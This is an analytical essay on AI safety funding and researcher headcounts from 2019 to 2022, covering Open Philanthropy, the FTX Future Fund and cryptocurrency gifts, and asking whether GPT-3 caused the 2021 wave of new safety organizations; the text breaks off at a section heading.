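Open Philanthropy's database records the full amount of a grant at the time of the award, even if the recipient will spend it over several years. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. (Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money.) A chart by award date shows almost $12 million for CHAI in 2021 and nothing for the next four years, but CHAI had about $2.4 million to spend in each of the five years.

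Grants to CSET distort the totals more. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* says that the original $55 million was for five years, or $11 million a year. CSET received another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million, for three years, that August. The next table spreads each of the three grants with a stated length equally across calendar years, starting with the year of the award.

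| Grant, in millions of dollars | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2019, by award date | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CSET, January 2019, spread | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| CHAI, January 2021, by award date | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| CHAI, January 2021, spread | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| CSET, August 2021, by award date | 0 | 0 | 38.9 | 0 |
| CSET, August 2021, spread | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
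| **All three, by award date** | **55.0** | **0** | **50.9** | **0** |
| **All three, spread** | **11.0** | **11.0** | **26.4** | **26.4** |

Counted by award date, funding fell sharply in 2020, recovered in 2021 and then fell sharply again. When the same grants are spread over time, funding stays level for two years and then more than doubles. The spread figures are only approximate, because CSET still had money from its first grant when it received the third. According to an article on CSET's website, the latest donation would last through 2025 and was worth $42 million, about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy reports.

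Lumpy grants also make it hard to measure a trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the foundation's inflation-adjusted yearly AI totals from 2015 to 2021 and finds an average rise of about $9 million a year. But with only seven totals, which vary widely, there would be about an 11 percent chance of a slope at least that steep even if there were no real trend. The average grant size did not clearly change.

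Whether funding rose or fell from 2021 to 2022 may depend on the date of one grant. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* lists a grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing among the major grants of 2021. The database dates a $13.3 million grant for such research to March 2022. If this is the same grant, counting it in 2021 would raise that year's minimum to $72 million and lower the 2022 total to $59 million.

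Some of the published figures have also changed since the awards. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* now lists $16.6 million for a group of alignment projects from April 2022, while an earlier copy of the data lists $14.5 million. Open Philanthropy changed the CHAI amount in 2024. Some grants are never made public, as commenters on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* point out. The general rise in funding is still clear, but a precise year-to-year growth rate means very little.

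### With and without policy

CSET advises the US government on security and new technologies rather than doing technical AI safety research, but its work may reduce the same dangers. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought officials paid too much attention to staying ahead in technology and too little to accidents and arms races. Counting CSET as AI safety in the broad sense is reasonable, but including it changes the funding trend.

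Including CSET, Open Philanthropy's AI grants were already at least $58 million in 2019 and reached $72 million in 2022. Policy grants were smaller in 2022, when about $11 million went to policy organizations, including $4.8 million for the Center for a New American Security. Another $13.3 million went to the MIT research on trends. The remaining $48 million or so went mostly to alignment research and to training new researchers. That is about four times the $12 million a year that the 2019 estimate left for everything besides CSET and OpenAI.

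The comparison is rough because one figure is a single year's awards and the other is a three-year average that includes other donors. If anything, including those donors makes the growth look too small. Ending the comparison in 2022 makes it look larger, because Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell afterwards, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024).

In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave another $72 million, as much as all its AI grants, to "effective altruism community growth" with a focus on the long-term future. Some of this money helped AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which ran courses on the subject, received $2 million. Other grants paid for summer programs for teenagers, a magazine and an office near Harvard, and it is unclear how much AI safety research these eventually produced. A grant's category can also change. One small grant for a university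 course was listed under community growth in the earlier data and is under AI risk in the current database.

### Facebook shares

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came mainly from shares in Facebook and in Asana, a software company Moskovitz started later. Facebook's share price almost tripled between January 2019 and September 2021, and Asana went public in September 2020. Metaculus put the couple's fortune at $22.8 billion in June 2021. Their giving to causes linked to effective altruism fell slightly, from $298 million in 2019 to $271 million in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, even though Facebook's shares were rising.

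A gift of $271 million is little more than 1 percent of such a fortune. The couple could have paid for every AI safety researcher in the world in 2019 with little effect on their wealth, so a shortage of money can't have held the field back. NunoSempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, plotted Moskovitz's wealth against Open Philanthropy's yearly giving and found little correlation.

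Wealth did affect longer-term plans. In 2021, Open Philanthropy tripled its support for the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $300 million. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) gave growth in the assets the foundation expected to distribute as one of several reasons. The same growth seems likely to have made the foundation more ambitious about AI, though Berger was writing only about health. Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) described technology and cryptocurrency fortunes as a fast-growing part of philanthropy overall.

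Share prices fell sharply in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It still recommended more than $650 million in grants, up from about $400 million. It cut its planned contribution to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million but expanded its spending on the long-term future, which includes AI. This suggests that the AI budget did not simply follow the stock market.

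Berger gives a more practical explanation, that Open Philanthropy had earlier been short of good projects to fund in these areas, and by 2022 there were enough for it to spend more. It also needed people to find and assess them, and hired 27 full-time staff between its reviews of 2020 and 2021 and another 38 the following year. On this account, new organizations such as Redwood were partly a cause of the larger budget, because they gave Open Philanthropy more to fund.

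### What the funders said about GPT-3

Neither of Open Philanthropy's annual reviews for 2021 and 2022 mentions GPT-3. Karnofsky and Berger wrote that they aimed to double total grants in 2022 and triple them by 2025, but the goal covered all causes and they did not connect it to AI progress. But they listed several new reports on AI, including one on the danger of AI systems that seek power and another on whether AI could make the economy grow much faster this century. The foundation's leaders were clearly thinking about powerful AI, as they had been since 2016.

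The largest grant of the period also came too early to be a response to GPT-3. Open Philanthropy funded CSET in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2 and 16 months before GPT-3. It based the grant on the general pace of research, arguing that if research kept progressing quickly, governments would want to do more about AI and would need good advice by then.

Effective altruists already wanted to spend more on AI before GPT-3. 80,000 Hours reports that leaders who met in 2020 thought about 28 percent of the movement's money and labor should go to AI, up from about 13 percent at the time. Leaders at a similar meeting in 2019 had given very similar answers. By 2022, AI grants were still only about 11 percent of what Open Philanthropy recommended, because its spending on other causes had grown as well. There is little sign that GPT-3 led it to drop its other plans.

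GPT-3 influenced which research Open Philanthropy funded more than how much it spent. The October 2021 request for deep learning proposals, which followed Cotra's essay, led to the largest AI grant of 2022. That grant was $14.5 million in the earlier data, a fifth of the year's total. Without GPT-3, Open Philanthropy probably would still have spent much of that money on AI safety, but less of it on language models.

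The FTX Future Fund explicitly linked its budget to forecasts about AI. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about how soon AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. It said it might be giving AI far too much or far too little attention. The fund had already been giving money to AI safety for half a year, so the prizes show that it cared about timelines, but not that a recent change in timelines had created its budget.

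### Gifts in cryptocurrency

In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Together, these gifts would have covered more than two and a half years of MIRI's spending at its 2020 level. The anonymous donor let MIRI use only $2.5 million a year until 2024 and the rest in 2025, so this gift too added much less to MIRI's annual budget than to its 2021 donation total.

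The gifts came months after MIRI had announced that its main research program had failed. The price of ether, Ethereum's currency, had risen more than tenfold in a year, which explains the timing better than anything in MIRI's research. Donors who thought advanced AI was close may also have wanted to keep MIRI going.

Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was much larger. FLI is a non-profit that works on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and Elon Musk had funded its first AI safety grants with $10 million in 2015. In May 2021 Buterin gave it $665 million in Shiba Inu, a dog-themed cryptocurrency that began as a joke. The coin's anonymous creator had sent Buterin half of the supply without asking him, partly as a publicity stunt, and Buterin gave much of it away. On paper, the gift to FLI was worth more than three times Open Philanthropy's listed AI grants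 for all four years combined.

FLI could not spend close to that amount at once. Selling so many coins would push the price down, and people who follow AI safety funding have guessed that FLI could get from $300 million to more than $500 million for them. FLI announced a $25 million grant program in 2021 with Buterin's support, but its AI safety grants in 2024 came to only about $5 million. Most lists of AI safety funding leave out the $665 million, which is sensible if they are meant to measure the money researchers had available. The gift still matters because it gave FLI the means to pay for research and campaigns for decades.

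The gift also had little to do with GPT-3. Buterin had been interested in dangers to humanity's survival for years, but he could give this much only because speculators had suddenly driven up the price of a joke cryptocurrency.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried had said for years that he wanted to earn a fortune to give it away. He became the richest person in the effective altruism movement apart from Moskovitz, and in April 2022 *Forbes* estimated his wealth at $24 billion. Most of it was his stake in FTX and digital coins connected with the exchange.

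The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year. It brought a second fortune into AI safety, but the people judging grants were not all new to the work. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had come from Open Philanthropy, where he was the grant investigator for the CHAI award. The fund acted quickly and let anyone apply, but accepted only about 4 percent of applications.

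By the end of June the fund had given about $20 million to AI safety, and by August about $32 million. That was more than two fifths of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2022. The largest grant on the list was $5 million for Ought to develop Elicit, its research assistant. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment. Smaller grants included $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety and $250,000 for a survey asking researchers when AI would outperform people. The $32 million figure may be too high, since the fund might not have paid all of these grants in full.

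*EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* suggests that FTX's money also let Open Philanthropy give more to the family of funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, because FTX was now paying for projects that Open Philanthropy might otherwise have supported. Some of the apparent growth elsewhere in 2022 may therefore have depended on FTX too.

In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which did not have it. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and said the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

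Organizations that had been promised grants but not yet paid lost the money, as Redwood lost its $6.6 million. People who had already been paid might have to return the money, even if they had spent it on rent. In a US bankruptcy, the administrators can often reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing, so that those paid last do not gain at the expense of other creditors. Grants made after about mid-August were therefore the most exposed, but the administrators could also pursue older ones on other grounds.

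Some grantees returned money voluntarily. ARC said it would give back its $1.25 million, and Open Philanthropy gave ARC the same amount that month, apparently to replace it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to pay FTX's administrators about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The administrators also went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

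Open Philanthropy offered help to affected grantees, but it could not replace a donor of this size. Many projects that had relied on FTX now competed for Open Philanthropy's support, and its assets had just fallen. It raised its standards for grants concerning the long-term future, so some projects it would have funded a few months earlier no longer qualified. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, later wrote that the collapse had left "a sizable funding gap" in work on AI risks and pandemics.

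All this happened in November 2022, and ChatGPT was released at the end of that month. AI safety therefore lost its second-largest source of new grants just before the public began to pay attention to AI. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's public grants for AI safety were about $400 million, more than five times as much as in 2022.

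## How many people worked on technical AI safety between 2019 and 2022?

Nobody kept a yearly count of the people working on technical AI safety. Published estimates rise from about 50 people in 2018 to about 300 in 2022, but much of that increase comes from differences in who was counted. The number of technical researchers probably at least doubled between 2019 and 2022. It is less clear whether the number went from about 50 to 100 or from about 140 to 300.

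Stephen McAleese, who later compiled the list of safety groups and their founding years, made the most detailed count in September 2022. He also collected earlier estimates, including ones from the news site Vox, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, and a presentation that was probably the *State of AI Report* (2021), an annual review by the technology investors Hogarth and Benaich. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, published his own counts in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). In December 2022, 80,000 Hours made an estimate based partly on AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people and organizations.

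| Source | Published | Technical researchers | Who is included | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox | December 2018 | About 50 | People working full-time anywhere in the world | Quoted an estimate without saying whose it was |
| Leech | 2020 | 37 | Full-time researchers who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research | Headcount |
| Hogarth and Benaich | October 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Alignment researchers at seven leading organizations | Their own research |
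| Todd | 2022 | About 100, up from 30 in 2017 | About ten groups of ten people | From memory |
| McAleese | September 2022 | 277, which he rounded to 300 (range 99 to 558) | Full-time equivalents, including students and independent researchers | Staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and asking people |
| 80,000 Hours, from AI Watch | December 2022 | 196 (range 76 to 536) | Full-time equivalents working directly on existential risk from AI | Staff lists, adjusted by judgment |

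An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

### Tracing the early figures

McAleese dated the Vox figure to 2020, but it comes from an article published in December 2018, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. The EA Handbook (2020) links to the original, whose web address includes the date 21 December 2018. The blog TheWAY (2018) reposted the article six days later, and the repost already contains the sentence about 50 people. The estimate therefore describes the field about a year and a half before GPT-3, or earlier.

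When dated correctly, Vox's figure fits quite well with Todd's. Growth from 30 researchers in 2017 to 100 in 2022 is about 27 percent a year, which would give 38 in 2018 and 62 in 2020. Todd's starting figure also looks reasonable. At the end of 2016, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had about a dozen technical safety researchers between them, and universities had a few more.

Todd calculated his 2022 figure quickly in a Twitter thread arguing against the idea that AI safety already had enough people. After reading McAleese's count, he said the thread had been "off the top of head" and had missed the last year of growth. He then adopted 300 as his own figure, but said it was more likely to be too high than too low. The field can hardly have tripled in the missing year, so he must also have accepted a wider definition or more groups.

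Hogarth and Benaich found fewer than 50 people working on long-term alignment at the major AI companies. The figure covers seven organizations, not the whole field, and excludes safety research on nearer-term problems. DeepMind had the largest team, while Anthropic had the highest share of its staff on alignment, at 42 percent. Their presentation lists Redwood, ARC and Ought separately as smaller, new groups.

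A year later, Hogarth and Benaich's State of AI (2022) estimated that 300 researchers across the whole field were working full-time on AI safety. McAleese and 80,000 Hours had already published the same figure, so this may not be an independent count. Its launch page, however, described the 300 as working "at large AI labs" and compared them with fewer than 100 in the previous report, which could mislead readers into thinking that the big companies had tripled their safety teams in a year. McAleese's estimates for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, made two weeks earlier, add up to only 55. That is slightly above Hogarth and Benaich's limit of 50 for the major companies in 2021, but both figures are too rough to measure one year's growth.

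### How the 2022 counts worked

McAleese listed 21 groups and estimated the number of researchers at each. The best evidence was a staff page that named everyone, and the next best was what people who worked there told him. For DeepMind and OpenAI, which employ many people besides safety researchers, he counted the different people who wrote their safety publications. He counted two people working 20 hours a week each as one full-time equivalent.

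Another 80 of the 277 were outside these groups, including independent researchers, students and participants in training programs such as MATS. McAleese had first estimated this number at 50, based on posts to the Alignment Forum. A reader objected that several of the forum's leading writers already worked at groups on the list, so McAleese was counting them twice. He then looked up everyone who had posted over about six months, removed the duplicates and got a higher number.

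The estimates for individual groups are also uncertain. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 15 safety researchers, but gave a range of 5 to 40. Anthropic had around 40 staff that spring, so the top of that range includes nearly everyone there. Counting all of them makes sense if building large models is part of Anthropic's safety work, as its founders say, but not if only alignment or interpretability experiments count. McAleese lowered his estimate for CHAI from 30 to 25 after readers pointed out that its website lists many graduate students and interns, some of whom did not work on safety.

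80,000 Hours combined three estimates of the number of technical AI safety researchers. The one from AI Watch had a mean of 196. A second, adapted from Leech's methods, had a mean of 580 and a range of 125 to 1,848. The third used McAleese's list with small changes and had a mean of 267. 80,000 Hours then took the geometric mean of the three, about 312, which reduces the influence of one very high estimate. Its final estimate was about 400 people in the whole field, three quarters of whom did technical work.

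Until 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people worked on AI safety, two thirds of them in technical work. That day, it raised its estimate of technical researchers from about 200 to about 300. It explained that the new figure was meant as a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the field.

### Who counts as a safety researcher?

The count is most uncertain for academics who work on related problems for other reasons. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail on unusual pictures may produce a method that alignment researchers need without ever thinking about AI escaping human control. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so even a small fraction doing useful work would outnumber everyone at MIRI, CHAI and the companies.

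He calculated the fraction from ordinary AI research that also helps make present systems safe and from research designed for that purpose. He multiplied each by the share that might carry over to AGI, then assumed that such work was 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at AGI. For example, if 1 percent of the work of 84,000 academics were relevant, it would be equivalent to the work of 840 people, or 168 after the reduction, which is more than Todd's estimate for the entire field in 2022.

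Buck Shlegeris replied that the reduction should probably be larger, because alignment needs people who are really trying to solve it. He thought researchers pursuing other goals rarely help with the core problems. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would say animal welfare gets plenty of attention just because many academics study animals. These are good reasons not to add thousands of academics to a headcount. Leech's point still matters for measuring the research itself, since safety groups did use methods from ordinary academic machine learning, such as the adversarial training in Redwood's injury experiment.

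Even within the dedicated groups, counts depended on who was included. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, but knew of only 37 who worked full-time on safety. He also cited a review of research from 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers. A count of roughly the same community could therefore be about 40 if based on full-time jobs, or about 110 if based on published work. In a later discussion, one researcher guessed 600, counting anyone "currently working seriously on at least one alignment project".

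Personal knowledge can correct errors in a staff page, but it also adds errors that are hard to check. When one person later reconstructed how he had made such a list, he said he had relied on well-connected people who said MIRI had many more staff than its website showed. He thought he had included research scholars at FHI because he expected their program to grow, which it did not.

### The same growth rate at three times the size

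McAleese also estimated how the number of researchers had changed over time. He had staff figures only for 2022, so he assumed each group had grown at a constant number of people per year, from zero in its founding year to its 2022 size. He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals, which gave growth of about 28 percent a year since 2000.

The table compares different calculations for the years around GPT-3. The last row applies McAleese's assumption to the groups and founding years he published. Its total for 2022 is 237 because that version of the list has older figures for some groups, including 50 independent researchers instead of 80.

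| Calculation | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth between Todd's figures for 2017 and 2022 | 49 | 62 | 79 | 100 |
| McAleese's 300 in 2022, worked back at 28 percent a year | 143 | 183 | 234 | 300 |
| McAleese's assumption, applied group by group | 80 | 107 | 137 | 237 |

The figures for 2019 to 2021 are all estimates, not counts. The first two rows differ by a factor of three in every year but rise at almost the same rate, so combining them can distort growth. For example, if Vox's 50 is misdated to 2020 and compared with McAleese's 300 in 2022, the field appears to have grown sixfold in two years. McAleese's own growth rate gives an increase of 64 percent over the same period.

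Todd and McAleese separately arrived at growth rates of 27 and 28 percent a year, but the close match is partly luck. Todd's rate depends on two round numbers. If there were 20 researchers in 2017, growth to 100 would be 38 percent a year, and if there were 40, it would be 20 percent. Keeping his original 2017 figure but replacing the 100 with the 300 he later adopted would make it 58 percent. McAleese's rate depends on his assumption about how groups grow. A rate between 20 and 40 percent a year is plausible.

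The group-by-group calculation has problems too. It starts every group from zero in its founding year, so it gives Redwood no staff in 2021, although Redwood had ten that October. The same rule would have given the six groups founded in 2022 no staff, so the table includes their staff in full. These groups account for 40 of the 100 people added that year. The increase from 137 to 237 reflects these choices more than hiring.

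### Why a growth curve cannot show the effect of GPT-3

An exponential curve has a single growth rate, so fitting one to the data cannot show that the rate changed. Suppose there were 100 researchers in 2019 and 210 in 2022. Steady growth of 28 percent a year would give 128 in 2020 and 164 in 2021. But the number could have stayed at 100 until the end of 2020 and then grown by 45 percent a year. An exponential curve drawn through the first and last points would be the same in both cases, even though growth sped up after GPT-3 only in the second.

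The data contain no staff numbers from before 2022, so a more flexible curve would not solve this. Only the founding dates can make the total rise faster in one year than in another. McAleese assumes that existing groups grew steadily. This gives OpenAI 13 safety staff in 2020 and 17 in 2021, despite the departures around the end of 2020. It also has MIRI growing slowly up to 2022, although MIRI probably shrank, from nearly 20 research staff in 2019 to McAleese's final estimate of 10.

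Counting everyone at a new group as growth can also overstate how many people entered the field, because some of them moved from other groups. Anthropic's safety researchers appear as growth in 2021 and 2022, but several of them had done similar work at OpenAI.

To find a break in the trend, someone would need to count the staff of every group on the same date each year, using the same definition and including groups that have since closed. Monthly starting dates would be better, because yearly totals combine the months before and after GPT-3's release in mid-2020. The records would also need to include each person's previous job, to separate newcomers from people moving between safety groups. Old copies of staff pages and LinkedIn profiles could supply much of this information. Even with these records, a faster rate after May 2020 would not establish which of the rival explanations was correct.

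Rice's database comes closest to having such records, since it gives starting years for most positions. It lists 823 that began in 2019, 828 in 2020, 801 in 2021 and 397 in 2022. The count stayed flat while Anthropic, ARC and Redwood started, then fell by half in the year with the most new groups, probably because the database was incomplete. Rice and his contributors last updated it in May 2023, and recent positions take time to find. It also covers far more than safety researchers. Its 326 people at OpenAI include Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Of nearly 8,000 positions, only 50 are labeled "technical research", and most of the others have no record of what the job was about.

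### The 2025 revision

McAleese repeated his estimate in 2025 and found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The growth rate for technical researchers fell to 21 percent a year. His 2022 curve had predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, about 20 percent below the new estimate of 604. That estimate may be slightly high, because a reader noticed that the list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

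The estimates for earlier years rose as well. Working back from 604 researchers at 21 percent annual growth gives about 233 in 2020, compared with 183 by the same method from the 2022 figures. One reader noted that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 to more than 100. This was partly because he had found more groups, and partly because he now assumed that each group had its 2025 staff in every year since its founding. He therefore counted DeepMind's 2025 team of 30 as 30 people in 2010, the year the company began and long before it had a safety team of that size.

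A researcher who had been in the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were doing such work then, compared with about 50 in the new model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The reader who had compared the 2016 estimates suggested that if each new search finds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest count is probably also too low, perhaps by a third or more. That is possible for the 2025 total, but the new assumption alone would raise the estimates for earlier years even if nobody had been missed.

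McAleese's 2025 graph counts each organization's 2025 staff from the year it was founded, so Anthropic's total for 2021 includes people it hired much later. The graph shows the number of researchers growing slowly until about 2020 and then much faster. This acceleration reflects the many organizations founded in 2021 and 2022, but it overstates how many people they employed at the time and is not separate evidence about hiring.

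There seems to be no count of the whole technical field for 2026 that uses the same method. 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI. This covers much more than technical safety, including the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. Whether a count includes trainees matters even more than it did in 2022, because 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Counting them all as researchers would make the field several times larger than McAleese's 2025 total.

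### Compared with people making AI more capable

In his 2022 thread, Todd compared his figure of 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a ratio of one to a thousand. Using McAleese's figure of 300, the ratio would be about one to 330. Todd's capabilities figure is close to Leech's estimate of the number of academic computer scientists in AI, most of whom apply or slightly adapt existing methods. McAleese thought only people who advance the state of the art should count as capability researchers, which would make the number far smaller, but he had no doubt that they still outnumbered safety researchers. Strictly, the same test should apply to safety researchers, since many of those counted were students who had yet to publish much.

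OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021, and McAleese estimated that 20 people worked on technical safety there in 2022. Technical safety staff were therefore probably 7 percent or less of the company, though the 300 include lawyers, recruiters and others who did no research.

Capability research may also have grown faster than safety research. Another reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis pointed out that OpenAI's staff had grown about tenfold since 2021, that staff at Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. The reader estimated that capability research was growing 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with McAleese's 21 percent for technical safety. Total staff and paper counts are poor measures of the number of capability researchers, but the estimates would have to be far off for safety research to have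 grown faster.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Hogarth and Benaich found fewer than 50 alignment researchers at the major companies in 2021, but Olson counted safety jobs more broadly, so the two figures don't show a sevenfold increase.

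## How much of the 2021 wave did GPT-3 cause?

Headcounts are too rough to show whether AI safety grew faster after GPT-3. The decisions of the new groups' founders and donors are better evidence. But "GPT-3 caused the wave" could mean three things, and someone could believe any of them without the others.

| Claim | What would have happened without GPT-3 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
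| Existence: GPT-3 made the groups exist | They would not have formed | Founders who had no earlier plan, pointed to GPT-3 at the time and had no other strong reason to start |
| Timing: GPT-3 brought the groups forward | They would have formed later | Founders who already had a plan and acted on it sooner than they had expected |
| Direction: GPT-3 shaped what the groups did | They would have formed but done other research | Research plans that changed after May 2020, or experiments that needed a model like GPT-3 |

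GPT-3's effect on what the new organizations researched is the easiest to check, because research leaves dated records. It is hardest to tell whether the organizations would have existed without GPT-3, because nobody can observe what people would have done in its absence.

### The order of events

ChatGPT came too late to have caused any of these groups to form, and the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, came too late to be a reason for founding Anthropic, ARC or Redwood. GPT-3 came early enough to have influenced them all. EleutherAI began within two months of the GPT-3 paper, Anthropic and ARC within a year, and Conjecture after almost two years. Redwood's first experiment began 14 months after the paper. But GPT-2 and the quarrels at OpenAI also came before all of these groups, so timing alone isn't enough to distinguish between these possible causes.

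The period between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is more informative. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, 15 months before GPT-3. Dario Amodei says GPT-2 convinced him that larger models would work, and Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI and Conjecture, tried to copy it. Neither started an organization in those 15 months. Stephen McAleese's list of technical safety groups includes none founded in 2019 and only three founded in 2020.

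GPT-2 was therefore probably not enough by itself to cause the 2021 wave. GPT-3 could have been the additional cause, but relations among OpenAI's leaders also broke down in early 2020, and MIRI gave up on its main research program that December.

The pandemic also makes the dates harder to interpret. CHAI, the Berkeley research center, spent about 20 percent less than planned in 2020 because of it. If other people put off their plans too, some of the groups that appeared in 2021 may have been delayed from 2020. The pandemic had the opposite effect on EleutherAI, whose founders had time for the project because they were stuck at home.

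### What people said then and what they say now

Many experts found GPT-3 unimpressive in the summer of 2020, but after ChatGPT it looked like an obvious warning. Someone who left a job in 2021 for several reasons could now easily remember GPT-3 as the main one, so reasons people wrote down at the time deserve more weight than later recollections.

By that standard, there is little evidence that GPT-3 caused the 2021 wave. Paul Christiano did not give it as a reason when he left OpenAI, nor did MIRI's director when ending MIRI's main program. Anthropic's first funding announcement mentioned it only as part of the team's past work. Conjecture did connect its plans to scaling when it launched in April 2022. The most vivid statement is an Anthropic founder's memory of seeing in 2020 what was coming, but the founder made it more than four years after GPT-3 came out.

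A founder's silence about GPT-3 is only weak evidence that it had no influence, though. People explaining a decision usually mention what was particular to them and leave out what everyone around them shared. Someone who opened a restaurant in 2021 might talk about an old boss and a cheap lease but not the end of lockdown. GPT-3 could have been a similar shared cause.

Founders also have reasons to prefer one account of why they left over another. Anthropic's founders look better if they left OpenAI because they saw where AI was going and felt a duty to act than if they lost a power struggle, while OpenAI's leaders look better if the group left out of ambition or personal dislike.

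This bias can also understate GPT-3's importance. Amodei says he believed in scaling before GPT-3, and it is flattering for an AI executive to have known all along. If he remembers believing it earlier than he did, GPT-3 did more to persuade him than he now says.

Statements that embarrass the speaker are more reliable because people are unlikely to invent them. Gwern admitted being wrong about scaling until GPT-3, which is good evidence that the model changed at least one careful observer's mind. Christiano's 2021 forecast for transformative AI looks far too late today, so it is credible evidence of what he believed then.

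### Plans that were older than GPT-3

Christiano had for years expected to return to theory, and had argued for prosaic alignment since 2016. Amodei had first considered leaving OpenAI in 2017. In 2019, leaders in effective altruism already wanted to spend a larger share of the movement's money on AI. These facts count against the claim that GPT-3 caused the founding of ARC and Anthropic, or that it gave donors the idea of spending more on AI.

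They count less against the claim about timing. Many people think about leaving a job for years and never do it. Amodei had been unhappy for at least three years when he left at the end of 2020, so something must explain why he left then. GPT-3 is a reasonable candidate because it gave his group a success to show investors, but the bitter round of staff reviews that March is another.

There is no sign that Redwood's or Conjecture's founders had comparable plans before GPT-3. Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues were working on another project until mid-2021. Leahy was thinking about a company by that autumn, but by then he had spent more than a year replicating GPT-3.

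### People who saw the same results and stayed

Several of the people who knew most about GPT-3's results left OpenAI, but many stayed, which suggests that the results alone were not enough to make people leave. Ilya Sutskever, Alec Radford and Mark Chen co-wrote both the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's July 2021 paper on Codex. Daniel Ziegler worked on GPT-3 and went to Redwood, not Anthropic. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic although he is not an author of the GPT-3 paper. Jan Leike left DeepMind to join OpenAI just as the Anthropic group was leaving.

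The people who left shared a trust in the Amodeis and a particular view of safety. In December 2021, an annual guide for AI safety donors described the departures as puzzling, because most of OpenAI's safety team had gone and it was unclear why they could not have done the same research at OpenAI. Their decision is hard to explain by GPT-3 alone, but much easier to explain if they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders.

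Outside OpenAI, Andy Jones wrote in 2021 that he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything for AI safety because of GPT-3. MIRI's staff saw the same results and did not switch to training language models. The safety researchers at DeepMind and CHAI mostly stayed in their jobs.

These different reactions show that GPT-3 was not enough by itself to make someone leave or start a group. It could still have contributed, perhaps only for people who already had a reason to move.

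### Why did people at the time think the field was growing?

Few people seem to have published an explanation of the growth in 2021 while it was happening. The annual donor guide said that funding and the number of researchers were both growing, but it had said so in the same words in 2018 and 2020. It said that AI safety was attracting researchers because the field had become more respectable and better funded. It had given the same reason in 2020, so this does not explain why 2021 was different. The guide mentioned GPT-3 as an achievement of OpenAI's but did not suggest that it had brought people into safety work.

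The guide gave a specific explanation only for independent researchers. It said that working on safety outside any organization had become a much more realistic career, largely because of the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund gave out about $5 million in 2021, roughly two thirds of it for AI. This plausibly explains the growth among individuals, but not why organizations formed.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), based on a catalog of the field's publications, also found that the field was growing rapidly, and it refers to deliberate efforts to expand it. Publications are a slow measure of growth, since a paper from early 2022 may come from someone who entered the field years earlier.

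### Surveys of how people entered

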